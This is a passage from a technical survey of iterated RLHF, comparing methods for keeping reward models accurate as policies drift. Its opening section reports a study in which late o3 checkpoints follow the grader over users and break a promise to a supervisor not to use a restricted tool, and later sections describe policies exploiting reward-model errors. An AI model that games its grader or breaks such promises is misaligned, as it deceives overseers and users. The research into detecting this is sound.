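The measures so far assess how well the reward model judges the policy. Researchers can also measure how strongly the policy's behaviour depends on what it has learned about the system that scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They call the scoring system a grader, a term that covers reward models and automatic tests of code.

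Normally a policy that aims at the grader's approval and one that aims at what users want behave identically, because the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as articles and training manuals. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a compact way of building lists in Python and users who prefer explicit loops. For the other copy, they described the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the compact style:

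grader gap = rate(grader prefers it, users don't) − rate(users prefer it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that behaviour follows the grader. The grader and users must have opposing preferences because, in early trials without this opposition, models sometimes inferred that if one party preferred a style, the others would too.

The gap tended to grow from earlier to later checkpoints when the documents set the grader against either users or OpenAI's leadership. It changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership. The strength of the trend varied between tasks.

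The clearest example is a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points.

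Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right target each time on short Python tasks. The gap was 86 points for a model that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards and 33 for the same model without that training. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, limits its claims to the kinds of task tested, mostly coding.

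This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a policy's behaviour depend more on what it has learned about its grader. It doesn't measure whether the reward model keeps up with the policy, because a policy can follow a grader closely whether the grader is right or wrong. It also doesn't show the two models changing together, since only the policy's checkpoints varied. It does give a reason to worry about errors in the reward model, because a policy that acts on what it has learned about its grader may exploit those errors in situations where it was never trained to do so.

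### Comparing weights and representations

No published study appears to have directly compared how the weights or internal representations of a policy and a reward model change during RLHF, so whether the two change in related ways is still an open question. Existing work does suggest how to design such a study.

To use the similarity between the policy's and the reward model's internal representations as a measure of RLHF's effect, both models would have to start from the same weights. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022) compared fine-tuned networks that had started from text training, image training or random weights, and found that their internal representations had little in common. If a policy and a reward model started from different weights, low similarity would be weak evidence about the effect of RLHF.

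The comparison would also need to use corresponding layers. *HAF-RM* (2024) treats the two models as one internal network with different final layers, so researchers could compare the internal layers and leave out the final ones. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) suits this comparison because its policy and reward models start from the same fine-tuned Gemma 9B network, and training updates both.

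Researchers could compare how the two models' weights change by subtracting each model's starting weights from its current ones and measuring the cosine similarity between the two changes. In a network with 9 billion weights, two random changes would have a cosine similarity of about 0.00001, so even 0.01 would be far from random. But that similarity could arise just because both models trained on the same kind of text.

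For internal representations, a common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers feed the same texts to both models and record the activations of a layer as matrices X and Y, with one row per text and each column shifted to average zero. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that both models arrange the texts in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale.

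A policy and its reward model could have high CKA without having influenced each other. *PRISM* (2026) found that reinforcement learning barely altered the policy's representations, with CKA above 0.998 between the policy before and after training, across three models and three kinds of text. If the reward model also stayed close to the shared starting point, the two would look almost identical. Researchers would need to compare how the representations changed in each round instead of comparing the complete representations.

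Researchers would also need a control run. Suppose run A produces policy πₐ and reward model Rₐ. Run B starts from the same weights and gets the same amount of training, but on unrelated preferences, and produces π_b and R_b. If πₐ resembles R_b as much as it resembles Rₐ, the resemblance comes from the shared starting weights or from training in general. Only a closer match within each run would suggest that the feedback loop links changes in the policy to changes in the reward model.

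The nearest work is *PoEM* (2026), which compared 20 policies trained with reinforcement learning on different rewards. For each policy, it examined the log-ratio, log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x), which measures how much training has changed the probability of a response. The policies varied along fewer independent directions than their rewards did, and combinations of policies trained on smaller reward models could predict the result of training on a larger reward model.

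The log-ratio also lets us compare a policy with its reward model without looking inside either. At the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, β times the log-ratio equals the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has multiplied the probability of response A relative to response B by 148. Since log 148 is about 5, the policy's behaviour implies a reward gap of 0.5. If the reward model scores A higher than B by 1, the policy has moved halfway to the optimum on that pair. Repeating this over many pairs and rounds would show how closely the policy follows each change in the reward model.

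*PoEM*'s result makes the control run more important for this comparison too, because if different rewards push policies in similar directions, a policy may match a reward model it never trained against. A convincing study would need several control runs, with preferences different enough to produce clearly different policies.

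## Retraining the reward model on fresh preferences each round

When a policy's responses have drifted from those its reward model was trained on, the most direct remedy is to collect preferences on the new responses and retrain the reward model. Developers who use iterated RLHF do this at regular intervals.

### The steps of one round

In full, the algorithm that Wolf and colleagues set out has six steps. In round k:

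1. The latest policy, πₖ₋₁, generates two responses to each prompt.
2. A judge picks the better response in each pair.
3. The developer decides whether to train on the new pairs alone or to add pairs from earlier rounds.
4. A new reward model trains on these data, starting from the same checkpoint as in every other round. The developer can use it alone or combine it with earlier reward models.
5. The developer chooses starting weights for the next policy, such as those of the fine-tuned model or those of πₖ₋₁.
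6. Reinforcement learning optimises this policy against the reward model, which produces πₖ.

The reward model stays frozen during step 6, so the policy can still over-optimise against it within a round. Unlike in one-round RLHF, the judge then evaluates outputs that exploit the reward model, and the next reward model can learn to score them lower.

The number of new comparisons per round varies greatly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a version for mathematical analysis with one per round, while companies usually collect thousands. Developers also have to choose which policy the KL penalty measures distance from. In the version that *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) analyses, it is always the original reference policy π₀. If the penalty measured distance only from the previous round's policy, the policy could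 move a little further from π₀ every round without any penalty on the total distance.

### How the method developed

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. The agent and the reward model trained together, as in the later Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues. To test whether fresh comparisons mattered, the researchers also ran a version that collected every comparison at the beginning, and it performed poorly. In Pong, the reward model learned only part of what the game rewards from the early comparisons. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same shots.

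Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 language model. They collected labels throughout a single PPO run and retrained the reward model 19 times. Each time, the reward model started again from the original language model and trained on all the labels collected so far, while the policy kept training without restarting. They compared this policy with one whose reward model was trained on the same number of labels, all for the original model's responses.

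For summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels over the one trained without them 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, which doesn't match its detailed results.) When the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or vivid style, they preferred it 50% and 52% of the time, so fresh labels made little or no difference. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may have needed too little data for fresh labels to matter. The summary results are noisy, since on Reddit posts a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which probably reflects chance differences between training runs.

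Collecting labels continuously also made it hard to check the labellers' work. Many of them seem to have judged summaries by whether the sentences came straight from the source, which is quick to check. The policy learned to copy whole sentences, and labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. By the time Ziegler and colleagues identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. They therefore recommended collecting a batch of labels, training the reward model, freezing it, optimising the policy and then repeating the cycle.

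*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic updated its reward models with fresh preferences roughly every week. The researchers added each batch of comparisons to the existing data, then trained new reward models and new policies. They called this "online" training, although they trained new models each time instead of continuing with the old ones. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected comparisons of responses from several policies at once, taken from different rounds and stages of training.

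Bai and colleagues' online policies did better than their earlier ones, but the online policies had also used about 20% more data and better training settings. To remove these advantages, the team ran a controlled comparison between two policies with 52 billion parameters, each with a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One reward model's data came only from early models, while the other's was split evenly between early models, best-of-N sampling and online policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. The result shows that data from stronger policies helps even when the amount of data is the same. It doesn't show that the data has to come from the latest policy, since the mixture was also more varied.

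The final reward model had trained on all three kinds of data, yet its accuracy fell from 74% on responses from early models to 70% on best-of-N responses and 67% on responses from online policies. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to good responses being harder to tell apart. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports results that support this explanation. Its reward model for helpfulness agreed with labellers on 81% of the pairs where they considered one response significantly better, but on only 55% of the pairs where they saw almost no difference.

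Meta also collected preferences every week, over 1.4 million comparisons in total. Its researchers warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly unless it trains on the latest policy's responses, but they give no measurements. The policy had a related problem. Up to the third version, each policy learned only from the previous version's best responses, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this. Forgetting can therefore affect either model if developers train it only on the latest data.

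### Fifteen versions of a chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta used iterated RLHF in a commercial product. The team developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each version, annotators compared responses, and the team retrained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on all the preferences collected so far, then trained a policy of the same size against it.

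Nie and colleagues tested successive reward models on each new batch of preferences, which shows how far the reward model fell behind between rounds. Annotators either judged the last response in a logged chat or talked to the character themselves in a live chat and judged its responses as they went.

| New batch (2024) | Logged chats, before retraining | Logged chats, after retraining | Live chats, before retraining | Live chats, after retraining |
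|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Retraining raised accuracy every time, but the improvement did not carry over to the next batch. The reward model that scored 72.1% on October's logged chats scored 55.7% on November's. On each new batch of live chats, the existing reward model's accuracy was close to chance before retraining. Retraining did preserve accuracy on older chats. After three more batches, the reward model scored 74.2% on September's logged chats, slightly higher than the original 72.5%.

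Other things besides the policy changed between batches. Meta was also adding features such as image generation, and many pairs included responses from other models or from rewriting prompts. Disagreement among annotators lowers the figures too. In a separate test, a reward model was 60% accurate on pairs with one randomly chosen annotator's label, but 71% accurate on pairs where three annotators agreed. The table therefore can't show how much of each drop came from the policy, but it shows that a reward model can do well on the data it has just learned and poorly on the data that follows.

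Fresh preferences did not prevent version 12 from being over-optimised. On users' chats, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, whereas successful versions had win rates of 50% to 65%. On internal test chats, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. In a week-long trial with real users, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the policy into responses that the reward model scored unreliably. They now aim for a win rate of 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 increased engagement again.

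Version 12 also used far too many emojis. The developers corrected this by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, so the recovery depended on people noticing the problem and intervening. The trials with real users provided an independent check, because neither the policy nor the reward model could change their results, but they measured engagement rather than the quality of a response.

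### Four rounds with a simulated judge

In a commercial product, the models, data and users all change together, which makes it hard to tell why one round goes better than another. Wolf and colleagues used their simulated judge to test the developer's decisions separately. Each of the four rounds added 1,000 labelled pairs. They trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps per round and evaluated it every 300 steps on 2,000 instructions it had not trained on. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

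The KL penalty was only 0.0001 per nat, so a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost just 0.02 points of reward. Policies could therefore move far enough to reveal errors that might not have appeared under a stronger penalty. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond about 200 nats and fell below zero.

The researchers varied three decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | The latest 1,000 pairs; all pairs so far; 1,000 pairs sampled equally from every round |
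| Reward | The latest reward model; the average score of all reward models so far; the lowest score that any of them gives; one model with their averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The supervised fine-tuned model; the previous round's final policy; a point between the previous round's starting and final weights |

The best results came from training on all preference pairs collected so far, using the latest reward model and restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model. With this combination, the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, and the policy reached a higher gold reward at a given KL divergence. Most settings improved little after the third round, and all still over-optimised slightly after the fourth.

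Pooling the preference pairs from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, however, the pooled data contained 4,000 pairs, while the other two options, sampling equally from all rounds and using only the latest pairs, had 1,000 each. The advantage of pooling may therefore come from having more data. Equal sampling was only slightly better than using the latest pairs, so including older pairs made little difference when the amount of data was the same.

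The clearest evidence that fresh data matters comes from training the reward model on only the latest pairs. When the policy restarted from the fine-tuned model each round, rounds 1 and 4 used the same number of pairs and the same starting weights for the policy and the reward model. The main difference was that the fine-tuned model wrote the pairs for round 1, while a policy trained with RLHF wrote those for round 4. The gold reward collapsed at high KL in round 1 but stayed positive in round 4. The effect was large, but Wolf and colleagues had only four seeds for this setting.

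This comparison also suggests that too little data doesn't fully explain the collapse. The first round had only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing. But if too little data had been the whole explanation, another 1,000 pairs from a different policy should not have prevented the collapse.

Combining several reward models protects the policy when they make different errors. For example, if three reward models give a response 2, 2.2 and 7 points, and the 7 is a mistake, averaging the scores still inflates the reward to 3.7, while taking the lowest gives 2. With reward models of 70 million parameters, none of the combinations clearly beat the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest both improved results substantially, and by the fourth round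 they came close to matching a reward model trained on the pooled data. Both methods require running every reward model during training, whereas averaging the models' weights leaves only one to run.

Restarting the policy from the fine-tuned model each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's final weights seldom recovered once they had over-optimised, and in rounds 3 and 4 their average gold reward never rose above zero. Policies that restarted but used data sampled in the same way improved every round, so the choice of data can't explain the failure.

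Wolf and colleagues blame the failure on a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Even an improved reward model gives nearly equal scores to nearly identical answers, so the policy has little to learn from.

The compromise between restarting and continuing sets each starting weight according to

θₖ(start) = (1 − η) · θₖ₋₁(start) + η · θₖ₋₁(final)

With η = 0.5, the policy keeps half of each round's weight change, so a weight that moved from 0.2 to 0.6 would start the next round at 0.4. With η = 1, the policy continues from its final weights. Results with this method improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely didn't recover.

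Continuing from the previous policy can still work under other conditions. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* compared two methods using a 9-billion-parameter policy and a simulated judge. One restarted both models after every 25,600 comparisons and retrained them on all the data. The other updated both models after every 64 comparisons and never restarted them. Both methods produced better policies than one-round RLHF did with the same number of comparisons.

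Earlier methods of the second kind had improved at first and then collapsed. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number to the signal that makes the policy more or less likely to produce a response. The basic signal is the response's predicted chance of winning minus 0.5, so a response with a 60% chance would get +0.1 and its rival −0.1. Adding 0.02, for example, changes these to +0.12 and −0.08. The policy also received fresh labels much more often than in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, where it trained for 6,000 steps between batches. Frequent labels may correct an exploit before the policy loses the variety it needs to recover.

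### Comparing the distributions of scores

Proxy and gold scores can have similar averages but differ on a small number of responses with very high scores. Those responses matter because optimisation makes them more common. To detect such differences, Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

They first rescaled both sets of scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that differences in units would not count. The square of the MMD is then

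MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are proxy scores and b and b′ are gold scores, all chosen at random. The function k measures how close two scores are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. One example is k(a, b) = e^(−(a − b)²/2). If the two distributions are the same, a proxy score and a gold score are as close on average as two proxy scores or two gold scores, so the MMD is zero.

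Suppose half of the gold scores are −1 and half are +1, while the proxy gives 90% of the responses −1/3 and the other 10% 3. Both sets of scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but MMD² is about 0.28 because the proxy gives a few responses much higher scores than the gold model gives to any.

In the experiment, the MMD fell at first as the policy trained, then rose again at high KL. It fell because a restarted policy begins with responses like those of the fine-tuned model, whereas the latest preference pairs come from a policy that has already gone through RLHF. As the new policy trains, its responses become more like those in the data, and the proxy scores them more accurately. If training continues, the policy moves beyond the data and the proxy is again scoring unfamiliar responses. The later rise happened in every round but was fastest in the first, so retraining reduced the problem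 at high KL but did not remove it.

A low MMD does not guarantee an accurate reward model, because MMD compares the overall distributions of scores, not the scores given to each response. If the proxy in the example gave −1 to every response with a gold score of +1 and vice versa, the two distributions would be identical and the MMD would be zero, but the proxy would misrank every pair of responses with different gold scores. A low MMD also doesn't guarantee the best policy. In the experiment, training only on the latest pairs gave a consistently low MMD in the fourth round, but pooling all the pairs produced a higher gold reward.

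### The reward model accumulates experience, but the policy starts again

In Wolf and colleagues' best set-up, the fourth reward model learns from responses by the fine-tuned model and the policies from the first three rounds. The fourth policy starts from the same weights as the first, so it performs better than the first because of its improved reward model rather than longer training. The reward model's weights are also reset each round, but its training data keep growing.

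In this arrangement, each policy serves partly as a test that reveals errors in the current reward model, and the next reward model learns from the results. The two models depend on each other, but they don't improve side by side. Restarting the policy also makes the test harder. In the Atari experiment, reward models that had worked well with one agent sometimes failed when Ibarz and colleagues used them to train a new agent from scratch. A developer who restarts the policy every round repeats that test, and the judge then labels whatever loopholes the new policy finds.

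Bai and colleagues likewise kept old comparisons and trained new policies. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) did the same over two rounds with an agent that builds towers on request. With Meta's methods, a new policy can also learn from responses that earlier models wrote, even when it does not inherit their weights. Training for the characters in *CharacterFlywheel* starts from Llama 3.1, but the policy then learns to imitate high-scoring responses from recent models. Llama 2's developers also reused the best responses from earlier versions. The reward model selects these responses, however, so ones that it overrates may be passed on too.

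It is uncertain how far Wolf and colleagues' results apply to large systems. Their reward models were much smaller than their policy, whereas Meta used 70 billion parameters for both. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies over-optimised less against larger reward models, and the gains from combining reward models changed noticeably between 70 and 160 million parameters. The slowdown in improvement after three rounds and a few thousand pairs would probably come at a different point for a company with a million comparisons.

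The simulated judge also makes the loop look safer than it would be with people, because the experiment could not reveal errors that start with the judge, such as the preference for copied sentences among Ziegler and colleagues' labellers. Experiments that deliberately plant a bias can test for such errors, and the theory of alignment collapse describes how the loop can make errors grow.

The advantage of pooling data may also depend on labelers' standards staying the same. Nie and colleagues credit the success of their pooled data partly to keeping their annotation guidelines as constant as possible. If people's standards shift between rounds, old and new labels will contradict each other, and a developer might get better results by discarding the oldest labels.

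## Updating the reward model without new human labels

Collecting new human comparisons takes time and money, so researchers have looked for ways to keep a reward model up to date without having people judge the policy's new responses. Some methods reweight the old comparisons, some use the models themselves to generate labels, and some adjust the reward model's internal features to suit the new responses.

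Without outside evidence, a method that collects no new human labels can only make better use of what the old labels and the existing models already contain. Suppose two groups of people agree about every comparison in the old data, but one group likes emojis and the other dislikes them. No old response contains an emoji, but the policy later starts using them. The method has the same labels and responses to work with for both groups, so it produces the same reward model for both, and that model will be wrong for at least one of them. Checking responses against reference answers avoids this problem because the answers are evidence from outside the policy and the reward model.

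### Reweighting the old comparisons

Old labels sometimes contain information that the reward model has not captured. In the earlier example of the straight-line reward model and answer length, the starting policy usually writes short answers, but one comparison in a thousand might involve answers of more than 400 words. The reward model will fit the other 999 and learn that longer is better. If the comparisons between long answers were given much more weight, it would learn the downward slope it needs after optimisation.

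Ackermann and colleagues use this idea to correct the inconsistency that they had found in ordinary reward modelling. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, multiplies the loss on each old comparison by an importance weight:

w = [π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)] / [π₀(y₁|x) · π₀(y₂|x)]

Here π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting policy, which wrote both responses. If the current policy is twice as likely as the starting policy to write y₁ and three times as likely to write y₂, the comparison gets a weight of 6. If it is half as likely to write each of them, the weight is 0.25. Averaged over the old comparisons, the weighted loss equals the ordinary loss on pairs written by the current policy. With unlimited data, the reward model would therefore fit the current policy's pairs as well as it can.

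The weights can become enormous, which is a problem when data is limited. If every token in a pair of 50-token summaries becomes 20% more likely, the pair's weight is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, and a handful of comparisons can then outweigh all the others. The paper's upper bound on the reward model's excess loss grows roughly in proportion to W/√N, where W is the largest weight and N is the number of comparisons, so if W is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights in their language-model experiments by raising them to the power 0.001.

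Training runs in stages. PPO trains the policy on 100,000 responses. The researchers then compute new weights for the old comparisons, retrain the reward model on the reweighted comparisons, and continue training the policy against it. They also move the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate near that policy. Three stages took 653 minutes, compared with 549 for ordinary PPO on the same number of responses.

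A gold model with 8 billion parameters labelled the comparisons and judged the final policies. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which it preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
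| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, and the others come from one run each. The gains were large for summaries but only three or four points for the chatbots. The win rate for summaries also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano did the labelling and judging, so the gains don't depend on that particular gold model. In a single longer run, a fourth stage added 2.7 points and a fifth added only 0.5.

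### How much the weights contribute

The full procedure changes more than the reward model's training data. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of the changes separately, with one run each, on summaries by Pythia 1B. Ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, and the full three-stage method had 71.7%. Moving the KL reference to the latest policy while keeping the original reward model achieved about two-thirds of that improvement, with a win rate of 67.5%. The full method also resets PPO's optimiser and its value network, which estimates the expected score, but this alone gave only 60.0%.

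Moving the reference lets the policy drift further in total. Weakening the ordinary penalty also improved PPO, but even the best setting did not match the full method. ProRL, a training method published at about the same time, uses the same step under the name "reference resets".

The retrained reward model could account for the remaining 4.2 points, but the evidence is weak. Win rates across three runs of ordinary PPO on the same task had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so a 4.2-point gap between two single runs could be partly due to chance.

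The flattened weights also seem unlikely to make much difference, because they are nearly equal. Raising a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ to the power of 0.001 gives e^0.1, or about 1.1. In the main experiments, the researchers replaced the denominator with a mixture of 90% of the old policy's probability and 10% of the new one's. This keeps the ratio below 10, and so the weight below about 1.002. A comparison that the new policy is e¹⁰⁰ times less likely to produce than the old policy still gets a weight of about 0.9.

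Making the weights stronger or weaker did not change the results in any regular way, as it should have if the weights were responsible for the gain. With two stages and no mixture, powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, while PPO had 64.4%. A power of 0.001 turns a weight of e¹⁰⁰ into 1.1 and a power of 0.03 turns it into 20, yet the higher power did no better. The paper does not include the most useful control, a power of zero, which would weight all comparisons equally, so the gain could come from retraining alone. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons may make different accidental errors, so the policy would no longer gain from exploiting the first model's errors.

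In theory, Ackermann and colleagues should retrain the reward model after every policy update, because the weights start to go out of date immediately. But retraining more often than once every 100,000 responses gave worse results. The researchers suspect this is because the value network needs time to become accurate after each reset.

The best evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem in which the policy chooses points on a plane. The true reward has many peaks and dips, and the reward model is too small to represent them all. With ordinary PPO, the policy improved at first, then got worse as it left the region that the reward model had fitted. Retraining the reward model with unflattened weights made it accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages. However, policies overlap far more in this problem than they do when they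 write whole paragraphs.

Reweighting changes how much each existing human judgement counts, but it adds no information about human preferences. If none of the old comparisons involves responses like the new ones, no set of weights can show which of the new responses people would prefer.

### Treating the newer policy's answers as better

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* trains the reward model on new responses and generates the labels automatically. In each iteration, the policy writes five responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting preferences. The updated policy and its predecessor then answer a separate set of prompts, and the method labels the updated policy's response as the better one. The method then trains a new reward model on these pairs and others that the original reward model labelled.

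If the update really improved the policy, most of these labels will be right, and they will cover the kinds of response the reward model is about to score. The test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and a reward model of the same size. The policy was evaluated on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares its answers with a reference model's and a statistical correction removes the effect of length. Its win rate rose from 23.1% to 54.1% after two updates. Iterated DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2% after three updates, despite using more prompts to train the policy.

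The reward model also improved. When the original and updated reward models chose among responses from the twice-updated policy, GPT-4 preferred the updated model's choices more often after each update. This is direct evidence that the reward model became better at judging recent responses, at least as measured by GPT-4. On RewardBench, a fixed test for reward models, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. The whole increase came from reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%, while small changes in the other categories cancelled out. Training a different policy, Mistral 7B, with the updated reward model instead of the original raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 42.0% to 46.8%.

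The labels assume that the policy has improved, so they can be wrong if it gained its reward by hacking. Suppose the reward model overrates bulleted lists by 1 point, people don't care about them, and an update raises the share of responses with lists from 20% to 80%. If the two policies' responses are otherwise equally good, only the new response has a list in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and only the old one does in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The method always labels the new response as better, so when only one response has a list, the labels favor it 16 to 1. A reward model that fits these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula will give lists an advantage of log 16, or about 2.8 points. This is almost three times the original error, and it will push the next policy further toward using lists.

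Two safeguards are meant to prevent bad labels, but both rely on the old reward model. The first uses it to compare saved versions of the new policy with the previous policy on 2,000 prompts. It keeps the version with the highest win rate and stops training if that rate is below 60%. The second discards a pair if the old reward model scores the new response much lower than the old response. In the lists example, this filter could remove the few pairs that count against lists and leave all the pairs that favour them.

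A longer experiment with four policy updates shows how the old reward model's opinion can differ from an outside judge's.

| Policy update | Win rate over previous policy, by the old reward model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

After the fourth update, the old reward model still preferred the new policy's answers on most prompts, even though GPT-4's judgements showed that the policy had become worse. Without the threshold, the method would have labelled the worse policy's answers as better. The threshold caught this decline because the win rate happened to fall below 60%. But a policy that hacks the reward model should have a high win rate. The over-optimised version 12 of Meta's chatbot had an unusually high win rate, so it would have passed a test that only rejects low ones.

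The researchers acknowledge that continuing their procedure without limit can lead to over-optimisation. They also prove that the procedure never makes things worse, but the proof assumes that the generated labels are correct on average, which is in doubt.

These labels contain no new human judgements. The old reward model's preferences shape the policy, so they also influence the responses used to train the next reward model. The researchers also tried labelling each pair directly with the old reward model's scores. The resulting reward model did slightly better on RewardBench, but the resulting policy did worse on AlpacaEval 2. Assuming that newer responses are better may therefore have helped the reward model judge the policy's recent responses, but it wasn't necessary for improving on RewardBench, which is a fixed test.

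### Treating the most common answer as correct

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) takes labels from agreement among the policy's own answers. The policy answers each prompt ten times, and another language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If the largest group has enough answers, for example five, the method labels that group's highest-scoring answer as better than a random answer from outside the group. The method then retrains the reward model on these pairs and the original human comparisons, and trains a new policy against it. A second version trains the reward model to represent what two answers to the same prompt have in common, without creating labels.

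Training with the generated labels produced modest gains. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to a reference model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for PPO in an earlier study. With 805 test prompts, the standard error of each figure is nearly 2 points. Ackermann and colleagues' own implementation of the method had a win rate of 57.1% on summaries by Pythia 1B, which was lower than PPO's, and its results varied widely between runs.

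Agreement among the policy's responses can be useful evidence when a question has one right answer, since mistakes are often more varied than correct answers. In that case, the method transfers information from the policy that the reward model may lack. Agreement doesn't show which tone or level of detail people prefer. RLHF also makes a policy's responses less varied, so if the policy has converged on an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model, that answer will form the largest group.

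### Making new responses look familiar

Another approach keeps the existing human labels and changes how the reward model represents responses. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, do this with a method called DIAL, which uses labelled old responses and unlabelled new ones. A small added network, the critic, learns to use the reward model's internal features to tell the two sets apart. The reward model is trained to make the features of the two sets indistinguishable while still predicting people's choices on the old pairs. This is intended to let the reward model tell good new responses from bad ones using the same features that work on the old ones.

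Wu and Choudhury support this with an inequality:

error on new responses ≤ error on old responses + (K/2) · D

D is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of responses, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other. K limits how quickly the reward model's score can change from one response to a similar one. DIAL tries to make both terms on the right side of the inequality small. But neither term depends on how people would judge the new responses, so the inequality can hold only if people's preferences about the old responses carry over to the new ones.

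The same weakness appears in a puzzle where the model has to find the odd one out in a list of foods. Suppose each labelled list has four fruits and a vegetable, and each unlabelled list has four vegetables and a fruit. The reward model could correctly match the odd item in one kind of list with the odd item in the other. It could also match fruits with fruits, learn to choose whatever is not a fruit, and get every unlabelled list wrong. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this kind of shortcut. In RLHF, a reward model could similarly match hacked new responses with good old ones. Still, on 20 pairs of food categories, DIAL often found a better rule than training on the labelled lists alone did, raising average accuracy on the unlabelled lists from 32% to 56%, where guessing gives 20%.

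Most of the DIAL experiments apply preferences to another language or writing style. The one RLHF test used 227 prompts that check whether a model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones such as "How do I kill a Python process?" After each pass of PPO through the prompts, the researchers adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses. Across three runs, the policy improved faster and did better on unseen prompts than it did with a frozen reward model. This is promising, but the correct behaviour in this task is always either to help or to refuse, and the new responses probably differ less from the old ones than they would after long training on open-ended requests.

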